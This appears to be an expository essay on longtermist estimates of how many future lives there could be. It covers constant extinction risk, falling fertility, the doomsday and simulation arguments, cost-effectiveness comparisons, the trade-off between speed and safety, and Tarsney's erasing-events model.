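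Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. As a society grows richer, it values survival more relative to further consumption, so it spends a growing share of its resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for a while, but under a range of conditions it then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while people who expect a catastrophe this century mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that a society spends its money optimally, whereas real countries tend to leave it to one another to pay for protecting the world.

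Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. A hostile artificial intelligence or an engineered disease could probably follow people to Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to establish, and the argument works only if the danger ends soon.

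In a footnote, Thorstad mentions a fourth reason but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper: advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, treats this as a serious possibility. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we get there. Together, these chances make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. That makes little difference if the starting figure is 10^52 lives, because 10^50 would remain.

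The post also argues that a short-lived civilisation could still contain a vast number of lives. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 10^23 digital lives per century. A civilisation that sustained that number for only 10,000 years would contain 10^25 lives, and even a one-in-a-million chance of this would add 10^19 lives to the expected total.

The post's general complaint is that Thorstad's arguments work only if the probability of a large future falls at least as fast as its size rises. This is true under a constant risk, because the probability of surviving to each further century is lower than for the one before by a fixed percentage. But nobody can be sure that the constant-risk model is correct, and a little doubt about it is enough to make the expected number of future lives very large again. One commenter replied that in ordinary life expected payoffs often do shrink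 as the promised rewards grow, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be an exception. Another pointed out that the case for reducing risk at first required only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology so powerful that it could remove all other dangers, which people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept.

The post's arithmetic is right. Thorstad shows that nobody has a good argument for expecting a safe future, but that doesn't justify being 99.9996% sure that the future won't be safe. The nautilus lineage has lasted about 500 million years, so an extinction risk of around one in a million per century is possible for an animal, though perhaps not for one that builds weapons.

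Thorstad also argues that keeping average risk low would require cooperation between generations. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later ones must run none to bring the average back down to one in a million. But a single century at 10% lowers the expected number of lives by only a tenth, so serious damage would require many such centuries. If one century in every thousand carried that risk, humanity could expect to last about a million years instead of a hundred million.

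Thorstad's critics can't claim that the restored figure of 10^14 expected lives is well founded. Someone who thinks 1% is too generous and prefers 0.01% gets 10^12 instead, and there is no evidence to decide between them.

### Fewer people in each generation

Estimates based on carrying capacity measure how many people the Earth or the Solar System could support, but not whether people will have enough children to reach that number. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, asked what would happen if the whole world settled at a birth rate like those now normal in rich countries. They followed the United Nations projections to 2100 and then assumed that every country would converge on the same fertility rate (the average number of children per woman).

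If the world's fertility rate settled at 1.66 children per woman, the rate in the United States in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. Geruso and Spears put the number of births so far at 120 billion, so about four fifths of all births would already have happened. MacAskill drew the future as rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion people, and said it would take five million of them to show everyone who might live. Geruso and Spears's estimate of future births would take only three of these stick figures.

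The number of further births in this table follows from the share of all human lives that they calculate would still be to come.

| Long-run fertility rate | Where it was typical in 2023 | Further births | Births fall below 10 million a year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | about 35 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | about 26 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | about 21 billion | 2345 |
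| 1.2 | East Asia | about 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | about 20 billion | 2270 |

The total is small for the same mathematical reason as in Thorstad's model. It takes about 2.05 births per woman to replace a generation, so at 1.66 each generation is 19% smaller than the last. All later generations together are then 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, times the size of the present one. A constant 19% risk of extinction gives the same multiple in Thorstad's model, where the steps are centuries instead of generations. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century to the population projection makes surprisingly little difference, because most of the projected births happen early. A rough calculation gives just under 20 billion further births.

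The projection is conditional, and Geruso and Spears admit there is "something silly" about following it down to the last couple. But they think the condition is likely to hold for a long time. Women's average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and it has not returned to 2 in any of them. They cite a forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of fertility remaining below replacement until 2300. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a later summary that draws on Geruso and Spears's 2025 book *After the Spike*, Geruso writes that no future is more likely than one in which people have too few children to replace their own generation.

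Recent figures mostly suggest that the world's population will peak and begin to fall this century. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) puts the peak at about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, with the population falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the organisation expected a decade earlier. The UN Population Division still presents its 2024 projections as current. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude from data on 236 countries that global fertility is probably already below replacement. According to 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper, their model projects a peak of nine billion people in 2056.

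The date and height of the population peak hardly affect the total number of future lives, which depends on fertility over the following centuries. Demographers have a good record over shorter periods. Geruso and Spears note that the United Nations' 1990 projection for 2025 was off by less than 4%. Projections over a few decades are easier because most of the people who will be parents in thirty years have already been born, but forecasters have no comparable information about the year 2500.

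One objection is that some groups, often religious ones, have large families, so their descendants will eventually make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many of their children adopt the habits of the surrounding society. They also cite simulations in which a small group with very high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

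The first two replies are good. The third shows that such a group couldn't prevent a decline over the next few centuries, but seven centuries is short compared with a million years. The total stays at 30 billion only if no group anywhere ever keeps its fertility above replacement for long before humanity dies out. Thorstad adds that labour-saving machines and fertility treatment haven't reversed the trend so far, but this too is better evidence about this century than about the next thousand centuries.

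The expected number is therefore still large, much as it was with continuing risk. Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast gives a 10% chance that fertility rises above replacement by 2300. If that led to a stable population of ten billion for a million years, the 10% chance would add 10^13 lives to the expected number, hundreds of times as many as would be lived during the whole projected decline. The EA Forum post makes the same argument with a 1% chance that our descendants try to fill the available space, which lowers the largest estimates by only two orders of magnitude.

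Geruso and Spears have a stronger argument, which doesn't assume that the decline lasts for ever. A world with a few hundred million people would have fewer scientists and a less productive economy, and it might not survive a disaster that a larger population could. Population decline could therefore prevent humanity from ever reaching the scenarios that account for most of the expected lives. They concede that artificial wombs or digital minds might make up for the missing births, but doubt that we should be confident of getting them before the decline takes hold. If a smaller population made the largest scenarios ten times less likely, the expected number of lives would fall by one order of magnitude. Only a far more drastic effect would bring it down to billions.

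Thorstad concludes from the demography that if only 20 or 30 billion more people will be born, but many more could be, raising the birth rate might do more good than preventing extinction. Thorstad also concludes that digital minds become more important, because their makers could program them to value expansion, and nothing we know about human families would then apply.

### The doomsday argument

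The doomsday argument is an attempt to show that a large future is improbable using only our place in the order of human births. Unlike the arguments from continuing risk and falling birth rates, it doesn't start from a claim about what will happen.

If only 200 billion people ever live, the chance of having your particular place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion. If 10^36 people ever live, it is 1 in 10^36. Your place is therefore evidence for the smaller total, and the strength of that evidence is the ratio of the two totals. Taking it into account means dividing the probability of each possible total by that total, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1.

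Suppose there are three possible futures: humanity dies out fairly soon, lasts about a million years on Earth, or fills the Milky Way.

| People who ever live | Probability before | Adds to the expected total | Probability after | Adds to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^11 | 50% | 10^11 | 99.8% | 2 × 10^11 |
| 10^14 | 49.99% | 5 × 10^13 | 0.2% | 2 × 10^11 |
| 10^36 | 0.01% | 10^32 | 1 in 2.5 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^7 |

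The expected total falls from 10^32 to 4 × 10^11 people, of whom 100 billion have already lived and about 300 billion are still to come. The largest scenario had supplied nearly all of the expected lives but now supplies almost none, because dividing its probability by its size cancels the advantage of being large. The EA Forum post says nobody can justify this cancellation for extinction risk, but here it follows from the argument.

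The usual reply to the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many people exist. Its supporters compare it to drawing lots, since the more people are ever born, the more chances there are for one of them to be you. The doomsday argument divides the probability of each total number of people by that total, and the assumption multiplies it by the same total, so the original probabilities are unchanged. But Newberry notes that philosophers haven't agreed about this kind of reasoning.

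The main objection to the self-indication assumption is that it makes us too confident of living in a crowded universe. If a physical theory implies a trillion times as many people as its rival, the assumption favours it by a trillion to one before anyone does an experiment. If a theory implies infinitely many people, it is favoured infinitely strongly. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. The physicist Ken Olum suggested that larger universes are less probable to begin with because they are more complicated, which would cancel the effect. The EA Forum post defends the self-indication assumption but rejects Olum's argument, because a universe with a thousand times as much in it isn't exactly a thousand times less probable.

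Accepting the assumption also lowers estimates of future lives. It underlies the calculation in which other civilisations take 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. That loss reduces the estimate by a factor of twenty, which is small compared with the reduction of 20 orders of magnitude that the assumption avoids.

Someone unsure whether the doomsday argument works might average the expected number of future lives with and without it, weighted by their credence in each. Even with 99% credence in the argument, the remaining 1% chance that the expected number is 10^32 brings the average to about 10^30. Whether to average over uncertainty about a principle of reasoning is disputed. If we should, the expected number would be small only if we were nearly certain that the doomsday argument is right.

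### The chance that we live in a simulation

The largest estimates assume that a future civilisation has enormous computing power. It might use some of that power to simulate its own past, including people like us. If it ran many simulations of this century, most of the people who seem to be living in it would be simulated. If a simulation's makers soon switch it off, the people inside have no long future to affect. The writer Brian Tomasik has used this idea to argue that the large estimates understate the importance of helping people in the near term relative to shaping the far future.

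Suppose, for illustration, that the future holds 10^38 lives, that one in a million of them is lived in a simulation of our century, and that each simulation contains 10^10 people. There would then be 10^32 simulated lives in 10^22 simulations. The chance that we are in the original century would be about 1 in 10^22, and the expected number of lives that depend on us would fall from 10^38 to 10^16.

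Starting from 10^58 lives gives the same answer. There would be 10^20 times as many lives at stake and 10^20 times as many simulations, so the two changes cancel. If a fixed share of future lives goes into simulations like these, the expected number of future lives is 10^10 divided by that share, however large the future is. A share of one in a thousand would give 10^13, and one in a trillion 10^22.

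Every step of the simulation argument is open to doubt. Future people might have no interest in simulating us, or might think it cruel. Simulated people might not be conscious, and some simulations might run for a very long time. If we have a 1% credence that nobody ever runs such simulations, it seems that we should keep 1% of the original estimate, unless we accept the self-indication assumption. That assumption favours worlds that contain more people in our position, and a world with 10^22 simulations of our century contains vastly more of them than a world with none. So the assumption that defends the large estimates against the doomsday argument also makes the simulation argument harder to escape. Estimates that leave out digital minds, such as the 10^14 for a humanity that stays on Earth, are largely unaffected, because the future they describe contains no simulated people.

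## When does the size of the future make no difference to the decision?

Depending on the assumptions, the expected number of future lives ranges from tens of billions to more than 10^58, but the best choice may be the same across that range. This can happen when one option beats the others even at the lowest estimate anyone would defend, and higher estimates only increase its lead. It can also happen when the number of lives multiplies both sides of the comparison and so cancels out.

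### Winning at the lowest figure

Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by 10^-8 is worth a hundred million lives, using a deliberately low figure of 10^16 future lives, all of them on Earth. Including space settlement or digital minds only increases that value. If the reduction is worth making at 10^16 lives, it is also worth making at 10^58, so the difference of 42 orders of magnitude doesn't change the decision.

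This works only if the expected number of future lives is at least as large as the figure used. With the same billion people on Earth but a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, the same cut saves about 50 lives.

A convenient way to test such arguments is to calculate the break-even probability, the smallest change in the chance of survival at which a long-term option equals a given present benefit. This probability is the present benefit divided by the expected number of future lives. The table lists it for a benefit of a million lives saved today.

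| Expected future lives | Assumptions behind the figure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^10 | Ten billion people per century, constant 20% risk | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| 10^14 | Earth only, for about a million years | 10^-8 |
| 10^16 | Earth only, for a billion years | 10^-10 |
| 10^24 | A 1 in 1,000 chance of filling the Solar System | 10^-18 |
| 10^58 | Digital minds around every reachable star | 10^-52 |

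With a threshold of 10^-52, almost any action that affects humanity's survival would pass. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call this kind of reasoning the "appeal to astronomical stakes". They note that Bostrom concluded in 2013 that reducing existential risk should dominate our concern for humanity as a whole, without estimating what any particular measure would achieve for its cost. With 10^14 future lives, we need such estimates, because lowering the risk by 10^-7 beats saving a million people but lowering it by 10^-9 doesn't.

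### Asteroids, pandemics and bednets

Greaves and MacAskill compare several real programmes with a benchmark of 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bednets. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, a programme must cut the risk of extinction by at least 2.5 × 10^-16 per $100 to match that benchmark.

Greaves and MacAskill's first case is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, including all those at least ten kilometres wide across 99% of the sky. They assume that an impact by one of the ten-kilometre asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that early warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth because people could try to deflect the asteroid or prepare bunkers and stores of food. On these assumptions,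 the survey cut the risk of extinction by 5 × 10^-16 per $100. For that figure to hold, the chance that such an asteroid was on its way would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Looking for the remaining asteroids is much less cost-effective. The chance that one at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next hundred years is now about 1 in 150 million, and finding nearly all of them could cost another $1.2 billion.

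Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century at 1 in 22,000. They use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of a $250 billion health programme that cuts that risk by 1%.

| Programme | Lives per $100 if 10^14 are expected | If 10^18 | If 10^24 | Expected lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid survey | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million | 5 × 10^13 |
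| Further asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Health spending against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million | 1.4 × 10^14 |

The last column, which is not in their paper, divides 0.025 by the cut in risk per $100. All three programmes beat bednets on the two larger estimates. On the restricted estimate of 10^14, only the past asteroid survey does, by a factor of two, and nobody can buy it any more. Further detection falls short by a factor of about 900. (Spending on AI safety also passes at 10^14, but its figures rest on expert judgement.)

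A factor of two is a narrow margin for a calculation based on guesses. If an asteroid impact had a 0.4% chance of causing extinction instead of 1%, the past survey would be less cost-effective than bednets too. The benchmark could also be too low. Greaves and MacAskill admit that more speculative ways of helping people now might do better than bednets, but say that even quite large adjustments would leave their argument largely unaffected. That is true if there will be 10^18 or more future lives, but at 10^14, an option that saved a life for less than $2,000 would beat the asteroid survey.

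The pandemic case is close enough that the decision could go either way. The 1 in 22,000 figure is the geometric mean of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two lower estimates, and their full range runs from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. With 10^14 lives at stake, the bottom of that range gives about 0.0007 lives per $100 and the top gives eight. Knowing the danger therefore matters as much here as knowing the size of the future.

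The calculation also counts only the lives that depend on preventing extinction. Better health systems would stop ordinary epidemics too, and if that saved 17 million people over the century, the programme would match bednets even with only 10^14 future lives. That seems easily achievable for $250 billion. But the case for the spending would then rest partly on benefits to people alive now or in the near future, so it would no longer show that the far future matters most.

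Greaves and MacAskill also answer the objection that no existing programme passes. They say society could pay for research into what would work, or save its money until something does. Suppose $1 million of research has a 10% chance of finding a way to spend $100 million that does ten times as much good as bednets. Spending the whole $101 million on bednets saves about 25,000 lives. Doing the research first, and buying bednets if it fails, is worth 47,500 lives on average. This makes it much harder to argue that nothing can be done for the far future. But the reply works only if the research has a fair chance of success, and that chance doesn't depend on the size of the future.

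### Passing the test doesn't set the budget

When a programme clearly beats bednets, we know only where the next $100 should go. Its advantage shrinks as people use up the best opportunities, and how soon it disappears depends on how large it was at first.

Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this with a model in which the benefit of spending grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. They suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk, about $1 billion a year, and divides the rest equally among everyone in the best case. Let R be how many times more good the next dollar does there than it would do for someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone $500 would take 4% of world income, which is 4,000 times the current spending on risk. The best share of world income to spend on risk, s, then satisfies:

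s/(1 − s) = R/4,000

R is proportional to the expected number of future lives, so multiplying that estimate by 1,000 can raise the best share of the world's budget from 0.25% (when R is 10) to 71% (when R is 10,000). Greaves and Tarsney think the evidence for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive, but any model with diminishing returns makes the best budget depend to some extent on the number of lives. A lower bound on that number can therefore show that the world should spend more without showing whether it should spend a few billion dollars more or tens of trillions.

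At the highest estimates, the long-term effects of nearly every choice seem to outweigh the immediate ones. Greaves and Tarsney consider the idea that even breakfast matters mainly for its effect on the far future, because a nutritious one makes you a little more productive and so adds slightly to economic growth. With 10^30 or 10^52 lives at stake, that effect could outweigh how much you enjoy the food. They find the reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. It also gives little help in choosing a breakfast, since faster growth might improve humanity's long-term prospects or damage them. If the future is large enough, long-term effects matter most for every option, so the decision depends on how those effects compare. The number of lives often makes no difference to that comparison.

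### Speed against safety

The best-known example is in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He calculated that every second of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^29 fewer lives, but he argued against hurrying. He wrote that one percentage point of extra safety would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He explained this only briefly, remarking that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades.

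The missing steps are short. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives to settle space, and suppose that this value accrues evenly over T years and that the end date is fixed. A delay of d years then loses the fraction d/T. Let p be the chance of survival without the delay, and q the amount by which the delay raises it. The two courses are equally good when:

(p + q) × V × (1 − d/T) = p × V

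V appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

d = T × q/(p + q)

If survival is otherwise almost certain, p + q is close to 1, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 0.01 × T years of delay, or ten million years when T is a billion. This is the minimum, because p + q can't be more than 1. With the same T, raising the chance from 80% to 81% is worth about 12 million years, and raising it from 10% to 11% is worth about 91 million.

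Bostrom's two estimates for the supercluster show how the number of lives per century cancels out. At 10^38 lives per century, ten million centuries contain 10^45 lives. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 10^43 expected lives, and a delay of 100,000 centuries loses the same number. If all the people are biological, at 10^23 lives per century, the gain and the loss are both 10^28. The estimates differ by 15 orders of magnitude, but under both, one percentage point of survival offsets a delay of 100,000 centuries.

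The same calculation makes the loss of 10^29 lives per second less alarming. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so a cut in risk of only 3 × 10^-17 would make up for the lives lost in one second.

### What the exchange rate depends on

The trade-off still depends on T, though not on V. If humanity can expect to last only another 500 years, as it can at a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, one percentage point of safety is worth five years of delay, which is short enough to constrain policy.

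Delay also puts some galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, and the geometry supports this figure. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume shrinks by three times the fraction that its radius does, so the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's count of three galaxies lost a year out of 20 billion gives one part in 6.7 billion, which agrees once we allow for rounding. A version of the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste suggests a similar limit with a cruder argument. The cosmos is about ten billion years old, so we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its value each year.

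Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that only the relative loss from delay matters, though losing whole galaxies every year might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". He estimates that 50 million years of delay would lose 1% of the galaxies within reach. He adds that if a year's delay made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, that would make up for the loss. But one part in fifteen billion would be enough, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed.

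Adding the two kinds of loss gives the following delays for one percentage point of safety, when survival is otherwise nearly certain.

| How long the future lasts (T) | Share of its value lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1 in 500 | 5 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 830 million | 8 million years |
| 10 trillion years | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

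For very long futures the loss of galaxies sets the limit, and making T longer still has no effect.

If you don't know T, the longest future you take seriously determines how long a delay you should accept to reduce existential risk, much as the largest scenario determines the expected number of lives. Suppose you are 99% sure that the future will last 500 years and 1% sure that it will last a billion, with the same number of lives per year in both cases. A delay of any length can lose at most 500 years' worth of lives in the short future, so nearly everything at stake belongs to the long one. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore still worth a delay of almost ten million years, ignoring the galaxies lost in the meantime.

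There may also be other dangers during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes Binder's model of the trade-off between the risk of launching a dangerous technology and the background risk of extinction from everything else. Waiting is worthwhile until the proportional rate at which safety improves falls to the level of the background risk. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, another year's wait has to raise the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1% of its current value, for instance from 80% to more than 80.08%. The number of future lives doesn't appear in this condition either.

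The trade-off between reducing extinction risk and developing technology sooner changes completely for people who hold a person-affecting view. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that if nobody alive will live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He considered this a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But if some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, they have a reason to want the technology soon.

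Bostrom gives a numerical example in the 2026 paper, which considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. Launching it at once then gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

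The same figures can be used to work out how long a reduction in risk is worth waiting for. Suppose the risk is 10%. In each year of delay, one person in forty dies before the launch and loses an average of 1,260 further years (90% of 1,400). The average loss across everyone is 31.5 years, or 30.5 after subtracting the year they live while waiting. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years, which justifies waiting about half a year. On total utilitarianism, with T at a billion years, the same reduction justified waiting ten million years. People who agree about every fact can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20 million about how long to wait, and better estimates of the number of future lives would not reduce their disagreement.

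### Which changes grow with the length of the future?

Speed and safety are two of several ways to change the long-run course of humanity. Ord works out what each is worth from his curve of humanity's value over time, and the table simplifies his results. "Level" means value per year, which for a total utilitarian is the total welfare of everyone alive then. T is again the duration, and the end date stays fixed.

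| Change | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Makes everything happen some years earlier | Years gained × (final level − present level) |
| Speed-up | Makes progress 1% faster for ever | About 1% × (final level − average level) × T |
| Gain | Adds a fixed amount of value to every year | That amount × T |
| Enhancement | Makes every year better by some percentage | That percentage × average level × T |
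| Cut in near-term existential risk | Raises the chance of survival by some percentage of itself | That percentage × average level × T |

The value of an advancement doesn't depend on how long the future is, even though its effects last for all of it. Making everything happen a year earlier in effect replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level. If there are 10^8 lives a year now and 10^36 a year at the end, this adds about 10^36 lives, whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion.

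The value of an advancement depends on whether the end date is fixed. If humanity will end because of something it invents, faster progress may bring the end forward as well. An advancement would then remove a year like the present one, a loss of 10^8 lives. Which case applies depends on why humanity ends, not on how large its future is. Ord adds that the answer could change again if the advancement skipped some of the danger that humanity would otherwise have faced.

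Enhancements and cuts in near-term risk multiply the whole future, so the average level and the duration cancel when we compare them, and only the percentages matter. If better moral values would make every future year 1% better, achieving them is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. Setting out for other galaxies a year earlier can be compared in the same way, because it adds one part in five billion to what humanity can reach. An advancement is harder to compare with a cut in risk. If the level is on a high plateau for most of the future, Ord finds that advancing a million-year future by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve.

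His comparisons hold only for changes that would never have happened otherwise. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought it forward rather than permanently changing the course of history. Many improvements that seem permanent may be advancements for the same reason, in which case their value doesn't grow with T. Extinction is different because nobody can make up for it later.

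Sometimes a choice depends on how many people are alive at any one time but not on how long the future lasts. Ord's examples of gains include saving a species or a work of art, if its value depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that saving an ecosystem is worth as much as 1,000 extra lives in every year of humanity's future, and that the same money could instead raise the chance of survival by one part in a million. If the population stays near today's level, with 10^8 lives a year, the extra chance of survival is worth 100 lives a year, so saving the ecosystem is better. At 10^36 lives a year, it is worth 10^30 lives a year, which is 10^27 times as much as the ecosystem.

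## When does the uncertainty change the decision?

The examples so far have mostly fixed an action's effect on the chance of survival at a number such as 10^-8 and varied only the number of future lives. But nobody knows the effect much better than the number of lives, and the two may be connected. An action could work in most possible futures and still achieve very little if it fails in the ones with the most lives.

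### Does the action work where the lives are?

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance that the future holds 10^11 lives and a 1% chance that it holds 10^24. One action raises the chance of survival by one in a million in both cases, and another does so only if the future holds 10^11 lives.

| Where the action works | Lives added in the small future | Lives added in the large future | Total |
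|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases | 0.99 × 10^11 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^5 | 0.01 × 10^24 × 10^-6 = 10^16 | about 10^16 |
| Small future only | 0.99 × 10^11 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^5 | 0 | about 10^5 |

The two actions have almost the same average effect on survival, but the first adds 100 billion times as many lives as the second. Multiplying the average number of lives (10^22) by the average change in survival (about 10^-6) gives 10^16 for both, which is right for the first action but far too high for the second.

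An action might make no difference in a large future because whatever makes the future large also removes the danger. For example, if humanity never develops much further, food stores could help people survive the winter after an asteroid impact. A humanity on its way to 10^24 lives might have been able to deflect the asteroid anyway. However, if the main danger comes from the same technology that people need to settle space, precautions matter most in the futures where that technology arrives.

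The failure has to be almost complete to make much difference. An action that raised the probability of survival in the large future by 10^-17 would add 10^5 lives there, as many as it adds in the small one. It is hard to be confident that an action's effect is smaller than that, and just as hard to be confident that it isn't slightly harmful. A change of −10^-17 in the large future would cancel everything the action gained in the small one.

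### Tarsney's comparison

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the future's importance grows faster with distance in time than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is a health programme that saves 333 people at $3,000 each, giving them an average of 30 more healthy years, or about 10,000 years in total. The second, which might be research on new pandemic diseases, slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney counts only the value this adds after those thousand years.

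To estimate how much $1 million raises the chance of survival, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance would rise by at least one percentage point. The money buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total. His estimate is therefore two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10^-14.

Tarsney considers this far too low, because the first efforts against a danger should achieve more than the average effort. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for biological risk imply between 6.4 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10 for the same sum. Another estimate he cites, that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, implies 10^-7. The estimates of what $1 million can do therefore span nearly seven orders of magnitude, even before we account for uncertainty about the number of future lives.

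The benefit of surviving also fades, because later events can erase it. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, either by evolving on Earth or by arriving from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether the action worked. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened in t years is e^(−rt), much as in the constant-risk models.

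Tarsney first applies this to a humanity that never leaves the Earth and stays at about its present size. Let p be the increase in the chance of survival and v the value of each year of civilisation. Over T years, the expected value of the action is:

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Six billion years of healthy life per calendar year are worth as much as 600,000 of the health programmes, so p × v is 1.2 × 10^-8. Tarsney sets T at 500 million years, roughly the earliest the Sun could make the Earth uninhabitable. Even if nothing erased the benefit in that time, the action would be worth only six health programmes. It is worth more than one programme only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^-8 per year, or roughly one in a million per century. He calls this threshold extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself exceed it.

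In his other model, people start to settle space after the thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years gives 6/r⁴, so a tenfold cut in r multiplies the value by ten thousand while the settlers are still inside the Milky Way. The break-even rate is about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century.

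| Rate of erasing events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth, in health programmes | Value if it settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The choice depends on a rate that nobody can estimate well. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 100 per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 1 in 10^20. The date when the last stars burn out has almost no effect. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 99% of the action's value comes in the first million years of the far future. He takes this as some reason to plan on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

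Uncertainty about the action's effect matters too. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by 10^-10 instead of 2 × 10^-14, and life in the Solar System becomes a hundred times as valuable as today, the break-even rate without interstellar settlement rises to 0.006 per year. Preventing extinction would then beat the health programme even with a 45% chance of an erasing event each century.

### What happens when the uncertain numbers are averaged?

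Tarsney thinks we shouldn't settle the question with a single value for each input, because a small credence in a favourable value can dominate the average. He doesn't draw up full probability distributions, because the answer would depend on tails he would have to invent. Instead, he asks how low a credence can reasonably be. He thinks we should give interstellar settlement at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If settlement happens, he thinks we should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to there being at most one erasing event per million years, and at least a 1 in 1 million chance to digital minds living the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives at a time around each star.

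The remaining probability goes to an Earth-bound humanity, 300 million people per star, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year.

| Favourable possibilities included | Their joint probability | Expected value, in health programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10^-3 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and a low rate | 10^-6 | 47 |
| Settlement and digital minds | 10^-9 | 1,100 |
| Settlement, a low rate and digital minds | 10^-12 | 160 billion |

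With settlement alone, the health programme does better by a factor of about 80,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a low rate reverses the result. Including a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of light speed raises the figure for settlement and digital minds about sixfold, to 6,800, but hardly changes the other rows.

An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested probabilities as low as 10^-1000 for digital minds and fast travel. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that he can't prove it from the evidence. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 47, because that row assumes neither.

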